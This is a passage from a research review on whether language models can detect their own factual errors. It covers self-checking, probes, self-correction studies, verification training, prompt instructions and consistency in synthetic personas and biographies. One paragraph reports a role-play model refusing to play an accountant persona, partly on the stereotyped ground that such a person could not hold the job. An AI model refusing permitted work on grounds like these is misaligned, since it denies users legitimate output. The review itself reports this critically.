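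So a model can be better at judging claims than at writing them, which means self-checking could be useful. But the theorem concerns random errors, and a model's own errors tend to be claims to which it assigns high probability. A judge that relies on the same probabilities will accept them. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has had only that training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

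### Judging a finished answer

The judge in that theorem is the kind the sceptic has in mind. Kumaran and colleagues call it first-order, meaning that the model's confidence in an answer is just the strength of the signal that produced it. In their trivia test, Gemma always chose the most probable next word, so a first-order check should always have favoured the answer already given. In a second-order system, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer and can reject it. Similarly, a person who can't recall the capital of Peru may still recognise that "Cusco" is wrong.

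To test whether Gemma's check relied only on the signal that had produced its answer, the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the words of the answer. They also had it state its confidence in one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Among the wrong answers, the probability predicted which ones Gemma would later reject no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.48), while the stated confidence did much better (0.74), so the check drew on something besides that signal.

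Much of this evaluation was already present before the request to check. A model processes text in order, so at the line break after the answer it has seen the question and the answer but not that request. A probe trained on Gemma's activations at that point predicted the model's later verdict with an AUROC of 0.986.

The researchers then tested whether Gemma used this information. They replaced the numbers for the words of the answer with averages, which almost destroyed Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original numbers only at the line break, in one middle layer, brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing only the information at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last word of the answer carried much of the same information.

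When Gemma checked its own answers, it flagged only 32% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. If a reader discarded every flagged answer from a set of 1,000, about 907 would remain, and the share of wrong answers would fall from 24.5% to about 18%.

A measure called d′ ("d prime") separates the ability to tell right from wrong from this leniency:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(32%) is −0.47 and z(2%) is −2.05. A d′ of 0 means the checker distinguishes errors from right answers no better than chance. Gemma's rounded rates give a d′ of −0.47 + 2.05, or 1.58. Kumaran and colleagues report 1.67, presumably from unrounded rates.

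Under the usual assumptions, a stricter checker with the same d′ of 1.67 could flag 80% of the errors, but it would also flag 20% of the right answers. In the same 1,000 answers, it would catch about 195 errors and wrongly reject about 151 right answers. Part of the apparent failure to notice errors therefore comes from a high threshold for objecting, but lowering that threshold means rejecting many more right answers.

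When Gemma then answered each question again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this gain must come from the second-order evaluation, because Gemma always chose the most probable word and so couldn't have improved through lucky sampling. But the first prompt banned reasoning and explanation, while the second answers were often discursive and sometimes included reasoning, so some of the gain may come from having room to reason. Gemma's verdicts also don't explain all the changes, since it had just endorsed about 328 of the 856 wrong answers it changed.

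The smaller Qwen2.5 7B had almost the same d′ on trivia, 1.63. Gemma did worse at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is closer to checking a biography. Its d′ for its own answers on that task was 0.70.

### Obvious mistakes and plausible ones

Kumaran and colleagues also gave Gemma wrong answers that it hadn't written. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o supplied a plausible wrong answer, one that was on topic but clearly wrong, and one from an unrelated subject. The table compares these answers with Gemma's own answers to the same questions.

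| Answer shown to Gemma | Wrong answers endorsed | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Planted, plausible | 31% | 2.57 |
| Planted, on topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| Planted, unrelated | 2% | 5.08 |

The gap between Gemma's own errors and the plausible planted ones is hard to interpret. The prompt called a planted answer "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer", which may have made Gemma less lenient, as the studies of conversational role suggest. What Gemma knew probably matters more. It made its own errors on questions it couldn't answer, but it knew the answers to most of the questions with planted errors, since it gave the right answer 75% to 83% of the time after seeing a planted one.

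The three kinds of planted answer are easier to compare because only their plausibility differed, while the questions and the label stayed the same. Gemma endorsed about one in three of the plausible errors and one in 50 of the unrelated ones.

If the same holds for biographies, glaring errors should be the easiest for a model to catch in its own text, and plausible falsehoods the hardest. But this is an inference from trivia and may not fully carry over. A mother's age of 190 is at least an age, so it is closer to the trivia answers that were on topic but clearly wrong than to the unrelated ones, and Gemma still endorsed 11% of those on-topic answers. Gemma was also asked directly whether a single short answer was correct. In a biography, the model first has to find the bad claim among dozens of good ones, and to catch Elsa's posthumous embassy it has to compare two claims.

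For glaring errors, the knowledge that the sceptic says must fail in both writing and checking is usually intact, and the model only has to apply it. A model that gives the age of Elsa's mother as 190, for example, still has information about how long people live. If it gets Elsa's birthplace wrong, however, it probably lacks the correct fact, so a check has little to work with.

### Probes that follow the model's opinion

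If a model's internal activations show whether a claim is true more reliably than its written answers do, a developer could read the activations directly instead of asking the model. Many researchers have trained probes to do this, using answers labelled right or wrong. But a model usually rates its right answers as more likely to be correct than its wrong ones, so a probe that seems to detect truth may instead be detecting the model's own rating.

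*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested whether probes detect the truth of an answer or the model's opinion of it, using cases where the two conflict. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, then judged their own answers. The test compared right answers that a model had confidently rejected with wrong answers that it had confidently endorsed. A probe that detects truth should score the rejected right answers higher, while one that detects the model's opinion should do the reverse.

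Lu built a simple probe from the average difference between right and wrong answers in one subject and tested it on the other. When comparing an endorsed wrong answer with a rejected right one, the probe scored the wrong answer higher 57% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and subject, even though Lu had built it only from labels of right and wrong.

Lu then estimated separate directions for the model's judgement and for actual correctness. In the conflicting cases, the judgement direction carried over to the other subject in every test, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction scored between 0.17 and 0.44, worse than guessing. The same contrast appeared on two further sets of questions not used to find the directions.

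These results suggest that good average performance doesn't make a probe reliable for finding errors the model treats as true. They don't show that the models lack any internal record of the truth, because Lu tested only simple linear directions, in fairly small models, and mostly in cases selected for confident disagreement. Within mathematics, the correctness direction did work for Llama 3.1 8B.

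The same caution applies to the AUROC of 0.986 for Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues trained that probe to predict Gemma's verdict rather than whether the answer was right. Its scores correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. A monitor built on it would flag most of the errors that Gemma already catches and miss most of the others.

Among the wrong answers that Gemma changed, a separate probe weakly predicted which new answers would be right (AUROC 0.61). Gemma's stated confidence and verdict were close to useless for this.

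### When a second look is worth having

A developer who can see a model's probabilities already has a measure of its confidence, so a separate check is useful only if it works better. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two methods on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. Five small models each picked an answer and then judged whether it was true.

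Phalod compared the verdict with the answer's total log-probability and its average log-probability per token. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B, the most successful checker.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, science | AUROC, misconceptions | Errors in the most confident half, science | Errors in the most confident half, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.56 | 0.59 | 36% | 39% |
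| Total log-probability | 0.75 | 0.74 | 15% | 26% |
| The model's own check | 0.89 | 0.67 | 12% | 35% |

The check was the best guide on the science questions but was worse on the misconceptions than the total log-probability, which takes no extra computation. The comparison isn't exact, because the total was also used to select its own answers. The result fits the sceptic's argument. A model can get a science question wrong through a slip that a second look exposes, while a popular myth seems right both times. Phalod notes that the two sets also differ in many other ways.

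The check made results worse for some models. TinyLlama, with about a billion parameters, scored 0.36 on the misconceptions, meaning it tended to give higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.49, compared with 0.61 for the average log-probability. However, both models got only about 28% of the four-option science questions right, close to chance, and the test allowed no reasoning before the verdict, so they may have lacked the knowledge or reasoning needed to check their answers.

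Having a model check its own writing is therefore worth trying when the model can do the task reasonably well and its mistakes are mostly slips. This kind of check is well suited to catching an impossible age, but not a wrong birthplace that the model only half recalls. It is also poorly suited to catching a mistake that appears in every draft, because the model will probably accept it again.

### The debate over self-correction

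In 2023 the evidence seemed to favour sceptics of self-checking. Huang and colleagues had models answer questions, review their answers and try again, without telling them whether they had been right. All these models are long out of date.

| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
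| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported large gains on the same tasks, but their software used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model couldn't replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions.

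Without it, the result depends on a balance. Let A be the first accuracy, w the share of wrong answers that the review puts right, and r the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

new accuracy = A × (1 − r) + (1 − A) × w,

and the review helps only if (1 − A) × w is greater than A × r. Suppose a review repairs a third of the errors. A model that starts at 75.5% can afford to spoil almost 11% of its right answers before it loses ground. One that starts at 95.5%, as GPT-4 did, can afford to spoil only about 1.6%. A good model therefore needs a very low false-alarm rate for self-correction to pay.

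The wording of the review prompt affects how far accuracy falls. Huang and colleagues suspected that asking GPT-3.5 to review an answer made it more likely to switch to another option. Llama 2's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 43.5% when it was told to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was told to verify whether its answer was correct.

Some apparent gains from self-checking came from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, self-review raised the model's score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any review, and self-review lowered this to 75.1%.

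In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and argued that any fair test of self-correction must start from the best first answer the model can give. By that standard, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone made self-correction work on general tasks. It did work with dependable outside feedback, after large-scale training, and on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as questions whose answers have parts the model can check separately. Self-correction was limited by models' ability to find errors rather than their ability to fix them.

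Biographies are partly suitable in this sense, since a model can check the mother's age alone, though not a contradiction between two claims.

More recent results are less discouraging. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* found gains over ordinary prompting, most consistently on tasks where answers are easy to verify, but it didn't test long-form writing or summaries. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models judged their own reasoning with 70% to 87% accuracy, and their corrections fixed more answers than they broke.

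Over repeated rounds of checking, the models flagged more of the wrong answers but recognised fewer of the right ones. The drop in right answers recognised is partly to be expected, because a right answer stays in the loop only if the model has already rejected it. When the models answered verification questions about the draft, as in Chain-of-Verification, the share of errors they caught rose only from 55% to 59%, and false alarms did not increase.

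Gemma's 3.7-point gain on trivia fits the same formula. The model had many errors to fix and rejected only 2% of its right answers. Huang and colleagues were right about the models and prompts they tested, but their results don't establish a permanent limit.

### Training a model to check

If knowledge were the only limit, training a model to check itself would achieve little unless it also taught the model new facts. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, tested a method called VeriFY, which trains models to decline a question when their answers to it don't hold up. They built each training example in five steps:

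1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a related question, for example by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implies.
3. The first model answers the related question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they don't, the example ends with a refusal to answer.

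After training, the model follows this routine on its own. The training examples include false answers, but the researchers excluded them from the text the model learns to reproduce, so that it would learn to check answers without learning the false ones. The table shows results on new trivia questions for the version that excludes everything up to the last false answer.

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Known answers withheld |
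|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% → 70.9% | 23.1% → 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% → 74.7% | 22.0% → 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% → 61.1% | 32.2% → 10.5% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% → 75.8% | 14.8% → 9.7% | 5.3% |

The last column gives the share of all questions that the original model got right and the trained one declined. Correct answers fell by slightly less than this, because the trained models also got some questions right that the original had not.

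For every 1,000 questions, Gemma 3 12B gave 159 fewer wrong answers and 59 fewer right ones. Llama gave 51 fewer wrong answers and 41 fewer right ones, a much worse trade-off. Neither trade-off might be worthwhile in a quiz, but in a biography, leaving out a true birthplace usually does less damage than including a false one.

The trained model withheld a larger share of its correct answers on unfamiliar material. On questions that require combining several facts, training raised the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were right from 44.2% to 54.3%, but it also led the model to withhold about 18% of the answers it could have given correctly.

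What the models learned seems to depend on their own knowledge. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on examples produced by a Qwen model, it hardly learned to decline, and the share of its answers that were correct rose only from 77.8% to 79.9%. This makes sense if the training teaches a model to act on its own uncertainty, since the Qwen model is uncertain about different things than Gemma is.

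VeriFY also trains the model only on examples in which its first answer was right and its second agreed, or its first was wrong and its second disagreed. The researchers discarded every case in which the model repeated a wrong answer. The training therefore has no examples of the model catching an error it makes consistently, and the sceptic's argument is strongest for those errors.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model to solve mathematics problems with training it only to judge its own solutions. The study used three Qwen2.5 models and tested how well they judged solutions written by another model.

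| Model | Correct verdicts before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to judge makes it better at both judging and solving problems, but that training it to solve problems doesn't make it a better judge. The claim about training to solve holds for the two smaller models. In the largest, that training improved the model's verdicts almost as much as training to judge did, so the difference may shrink as models grow.

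More surprisingly, the models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve, averaged over six sets. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge solved 38.4%, compared with 38.9% for the one trained to solve, and used roughly a quarter as many tokens. But it did worse on one of the hardest sets, problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, where it solved 11.7%, compared with 18.1% for the model trained to solve.

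Both methods train a model to use its stored information more carefully, and both depend on questions with known answers. For plausible falsehoods in biographies, researchers must collect records of real lives to get those answers. Examples of obvious errors would be much easier to produce, since anyone can label the claim that a mother died at 190 as a mistake, but neither study trained a model on them.

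## Whether instructions about people and plausibility reduce glaring errors

Users who can't retrain a language model can still add instructions to its prompt. Some did this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that would write realistic answers to nonsense questions. In July 2022, the programmer Simon Willison shared another user's remedy in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. The prompt introduced a series of questions and included instructions to answer "yo be real" to nonsensical ones and to answer normally if a question was about something that had really happened.

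Willison gave no measurements, so we don't know how well the prompt worked. It contained no facts, but it gave the model an acceptable way to object. It didn't cover questions that make sense but assume something false, such as why Elsa Marlow stayed in Peru after her death. It also applied only to the user's questions, whereas in a biography the nonsense is in the model's own sentences.

### Three kinds of instruction

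An instruction meant to prevent glaring errors can do one of three things:

- It can ask for accuracy, as in "Make sure everything in the biography is true."
- It can ask for a check on possibility, as in "Check that each claim could be true and fits the others."
- It can state facts about people, as in "Nobody is known to have lived to 123, and nobody holds office after death."

The table shows what each could do for the Elsa Marlow biography if the model followed it perfectly.

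| Fault | Ask for accuracy | Ask for a possibility check | State facts about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An only child with a brother | Covers it without naming it | Catches it if the model compares the two phrases | Catches it only if a rule mentions siblings |
| In office until 1963, dead in 1961 | Covers it without naming it | Catches it if the model compares the two dates | Catches it with a rule about office and death |
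| A mother who died aged 190 | Covers it without naming it | Catches it | Catches it with a rule about lifespans |
| A doctorate at about 13 | Might prompt some doubt | Should let it through, since Karl Witte did it | Flags it with a rule about ages for degrees |
| Born in Leeds | Might lead a doubtful model to leave it out | Misses it | Misses it |

Models almost certainly know the facts in the third column already. Stating them could still help by telling the model where to look. For example, a rule about office and death picks out the few pairs of statements that need comparing here.

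### Asking whether a task is possible

Wu and colleagues tested three instructions of the second kind on two models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used SaliTrap, their set of requests that each depend on something impossible.

With the open check, the model first had to consider whether the tools, materials or conditions met the real-world requirements of the task, and to stop if they didn't. With the forced verdict, it had to say in one sentence whether the task was feasible, then carry on if it was or explain and stop if it wasn't. The third instruction was a warning that the question might contain a hidden premise that couldn't be realised.

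| Model | Instruction | Avoided the trap | Never objected | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 47.0% |
| | Open check | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.2% |
| | Warning | 47.8% | 5.1% | 47.1% |
| | Forced verdict | 43.8% | 0.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 13.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| | Open check | 42.5% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| | Warning | 34.7% | 12.2% | 53.1% |
| | Forced verdict | 32.1% | 1.2% | 66.7% |

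The last column is 100% minus the other two. It covers answers in which the model objected late or objected but did the task anyway, and any refusals that gave no sound reason.

All three instructions helped both models, and the open check helped most. The forced verdict led the model to object at some point more often than the other instructions did, but it was the least effective at getting the model to stop. Wu and colleagues suggest that the fixed format sometimes produced a routine verdict that didn't affect the rest of the answer. Similarly, a model writing a biography could write "All claims are plausible" and then give the mother's age as 190.

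The open check raised each model's score by about 30 points, which roughly doubled GLM-5.1's score and tripled DeepSeek's. Wu and colleagues write that the gains were largest where the starting score was lowest, but this is true only of the ratios. Small differences between instructions also deserve some caution, because DeepSeek never objected to 51.8% of the requests in the paper's main test, compared with 43.0% in this trial's run without an added instruction.

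An instruction can also spoil answers that were right without it. Wu and colleagues give a formula for this:

gain = R − Q,

where R is the share of requests that the instruction rescues and Q is the share that the model handled correctly before and now gets wrong. They don't report R or Q. GLM-5.1's gain of 31.5 points could mean that the open check rescued 31.5% of the requests and spoiled none, or that it rescued 40% and spoiled 8.5%.

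A bigger gap is that SaliTrap contains no sound requests, so it cannot measure false alarms. Wagner's results suggest that false alarms are a risk, since Llama 3.1 8B challenged more than half of the sound questions when told to point out false assumptions.

The results also don't transfer directly to a system prompt for biographies. Wu and colleagues call the instructions system-level but placed them at the start of each question. The open check mentions tools and materials, not dates or ages. The published figures combine all four types of trap. As in the GPT-3 prompt, the fault was always in the user's request.

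### Asking for accuracy

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make mistakes on facts they know, including after a request for accuracy. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each trivia question six times and counted a fact as known if all six answers were right. Then they asked about the known facts again with different text in front of the question.

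One group of prompts contained demands for the truth, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." A second group imitated realistic use, with pleas for help and carefully written professional instructions. Another prompt, full of typos, described a student named Bob who only needed to pass a hard test and would do his best. The table gives the range of error rates across the three models on two sets of questions.

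| Prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for truth | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Realistic use | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Bob, who only needs to pass | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

When told to give "facts and precision", Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean. On any set of questions, no model scored more than 2.7 points higher with the demand for truth than with the prompt about Bob. The wording had more effect on which facts the models got wrong than on how many. Of the questions a model got wrong with at least one of two kinds of prompt, it got only 29% to 47% wrong with both.

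The study didn't test a plain prompt for comparison, so these figures don't show that asking for accuracy is useless. Simhi and colleagues had selected facts on which the model had a perfect record, so some errors were bound to appear in any new round of questions. The models also seem to be base versions, not trained to follow instructions, and their answers were at most five tokens long. A current chat model writing a biography might respond more to the same request for accuracy.

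The computer scientist Daniel M. Russell asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, for a 500-word biography of himself and judged it about half right. He tried again, adding a request to be "as accurate as possible" and to give citations. Many of the supposed facts changed, but the biography was no better, and the cited works often didn't support the claims. One retry is weak evidence of the added words' effect, because the same request can produce different biographies.

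Wu and colleagues' warning raised scores by more than 20 points, while the demand for truth did barely better than the prompt about Bob, possibly because the warning named the kind of fault to look for. That explanation would also fit *The Self-Correction Illusion*, in which a general warning about errors in earlier thoughts did little, but the tasks are so different that this is only a guess. Adding "Wait" after an error helped a great deal without naming any fault, though in that experiment the error was the last thing the model had read.

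### Keeping invented people consistent

The instruction to state facts about people is the most relevant to impossible biographies. The closest evidence comes from researchers who generate large numbers of synthetic personas to simulate survey respondents or create training data. A persona can easily be impossible if a program picks its features at random.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, sampled 2,000 combinations of 26 attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status. Human annotators, who settled disagreements by discussion, removed 856 of these profiles (43%), including married young children and a five-year-old accountant. Some of the removed profiles were merely incomplete, so the 43% isn't a rate of contradictions. The faults also came from random sampling, not from a model's writing.

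Inoshita and Harada (2025), in *Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models*, automated the screening in two steps. A program first applies a list of allowed combinations, which rules out a lawyer still at elementary school. A language model then labels each remaining profile "natural", "rare but plausible" or "implausible", and the program discards only the implausible ones. The second step is meant to catch odd combinations that the rules missed.

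Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *ProfileFoundry*, used code alone to generate 100,000 fictional adults. The program chooses a person's age first, which limits the rest of the profile. A bachelor's degree requires an age of at least 21, a master's 22 and a doctorate 25. Children's ages depend on their parents' ages, and no event can come before a person's birth. All 90,000 profiles given the full set of checks passed. Selvam and Ghosh note that this shows only that the profiles obey the program's rules, not that the rules are realistic.

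These rules would have blocked Elsa's doctorate at 13, but they don't cover her embassy. ProfileFoundry's life events include marriages, moves and job changes, but not deaths, so it doesn't need a rule about what people can do after they die.

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) relies more on instructions. Three language models wrote more than 740,000 adult profiles from prompts that supplied some of the background and required the person's writing style to fit it. But a different model then scored every profile for coherence and realism. If a job title didn't suit the person's age, the system rewrote it and had the profile scored again. About 95% of the profiles were kept.

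None of these projects measured the effect of instructions alone. In the first three, annotators, code or a second model caught the impossible people, and the fourth combined its instructions with a second model. This suggests that developers don't trust a prompt alone to prevent these errors, although they may have found the other methods convenient.

Code can also check a profile more easily than a biography. A profile has separate fields for age and occupation, so a program can compare them directly. In a biography, something must first extract the dates from the prose and work out whom they describe. A program could then easily compare "in office until 1963" with "died 1961" for the same woman.

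### Measured contradictions in life stories

Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHIA*, counted contradictions in personas written as prose, which makes their results more relevant to biographies. Gemma 3 27B wrote a first-person life story for each of a set of real users of the social network Bluesky, based on the user's posts. The researchers compared these stories with short self-descriptions written by people and with stories from Anthology, an earlier collection that Llama 3 70B wrote without users' posts. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed pairs of passages that contradicted each other.

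| Source of the stories | Stories with a contradiction | Contradictions per story | Average length in words | Contradictions per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology | 63% | 0.959 | 377 | 2.5 |
| Synthia | 18% | 0.221 | 311 | 0.7 |
| People | 4% | 0.047 | 33 | 1.4 |

The paper prints the second column as 0.63%, 0.18% and 0.04%, but these must be proportions, meaning 63%, 18% and 4%. If only 0.63% of the Anthology stories had contained a contradiction, those stories would have needed about 152 contradictions each, on average, to produce the overall average of 0.959 per story.

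Descriptions written by people had the fewest contradictions per story, but they were only about a tenth as long as Synthia's. Per word, the judge flagged about twice as many contradictions in the human descriptions as in Synthia's, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the paper's averages. However, the human rate comes from very short texts, and the judge agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time.

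Real posts probably helped Synthia, because the model had less to invent. In a separate check, the share of claims that the posts supported rose from 58% for users with fewer than 20 posts to 75% for those with more than 200. But the two collections also came from different models, and Synthia used a much lower temperature, so the posts may not explain the whole difference. Synthia added source material but did not test rules about human lives.

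### Rare lives and stereotypes

Rahimzadeh and colleagues' examples of contradictions include a person from a wealthy family whose immigrant parents need help with living expenses. This is unusual but quite possible, since immigrants can be rich and rich families can lose their money. Calling it a contradiction requires an assumption about what immigrants or wealthy families are typically like.

Rules for generating personas contain similar assumptions. ProfileFoundry's minimum age of 25 for a doctorate would exclude Karl Witte, and the program never has anyone over 55 living with an unmarried partner, though many people that age do. Selvam and Ghosh describe these rules as modelling assumptions and warn that linking education, occupation and salary can encode stereotypes. They deliberately keep some unlikely combinations, such as people with doctorates who work outside the professions.

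A model can apply assumptions of this kind without being given a rule. In Xiao and colleagues' study, HER-32B, a model trained for role-play, refused to play one accountant because the profile seemed contradictory. One of its reasons, that the accountant had no education, was fair. The other was that someone so neurotic and disagreeable was unlikely to have a stable career in accounting, but Xiao and colleagues had deliberately kept such profiles because people like that exist.

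Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, found a related problem when five models answered a questionnaire about abortion stigma as 627 fictional women. Four of the models portrayed Black women as significantly more worried about other people's judgment than White women, although the difference was reversed in the comparison sample of real patients. The study didn't test plausibility rules, but if models already infer people's feelings from their race, an instruction to keep people typical could worsen this problem.

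Doan and colleagues ran into the problem while building their profiles. At first, their Swiss personas were most often watchmakers or software engineers, so they began choosing occupations without regard to region. This made each profile less typical of its country, but watchmakers were no longer overrepresented among the Swiss personas.

A rule that excludes rare cases does little harm when the people are invented, because the program can generate others. In a biography, the same rule deletes a true fact about a real person, often the most interesting one. President Tyler's family shows that no age limit can catch every skipped generation without also rejecting real exceptions.

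Rules about human limits are safer than rules about typical lives. "Nobody is known to have lived to 123" excludes no documented life, but "people earn doctorates after 25" excludes real ones. Even a rule about death needs careful wording, since people can publish books and receive medals after they die. Inoshita and Harada's middle label is useful for cases like Witte's, because a model could keep a rare but plausible claim and mark it for someone to look up.

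### A trial on free-form biographies

None of the studies above gave a model facts about human lives and then counted the impossible claims in the biographies it wrote. A trial could do this with current models and five versions of the prompt:

1. The request for a biography alone.
2. The request plus harmless text as long as the longest instruction.
3. The request plus an instruction to be accurate.
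4. The request plus an instruction to check whether each claim is possible and fits the others.
5. The request plus specific facts about lifespans, schooling, parenthood and death.

The harmless text would show whether adding any text at all changes the result. The subjects should include famous people, obscure people, people who share a name, and people whose unusual lives are well documented, such as Witte and the Tylers. Without that last group, an instruction that made the model leave out every unusual life, even the real ones, would look like a success.

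Readers who didn't know which prompt had produced a text would mark its glaring errors, and researchers with access to records would check a sample for plausible falsehoods. The main measure would be glaring errors per 100 statements, because a model can also avoid errors by writing less or leaving out dates. For the same reason, the trial should report the number of statements and the share of true but unusual facts that the model kept.

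The number of biographies needed depends on how common the errors are. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the prompt needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

biographies, each of a different person, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with a glaring error under the two prompts being compared. If an instruction cut that share from 2% to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 biographies per prompt. A cut from 20% to 10% would need only about 200.

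Nobody knows how often current models make glaring errors, and the rate may well be low. A cheaper trial could raise the rate by having models write from notes that mix two people with the same name, as Chiang and Lee did. The results would apply to writing from muddled sources, but perhaps not to writing from memory.

If the possibility check worked as well as the specific facts, a reminder to use existing knowledge would be enough without a list of rules. If the specific facts worked better, the model's difficulty would more likely be knowing which claims to compare. The researchers should also repeat the best version inside a long system prompt like those companies use, because the template that solved the car wash problem usually failed inside such prompts. An instruction about human lifespans could lose its effect there too.
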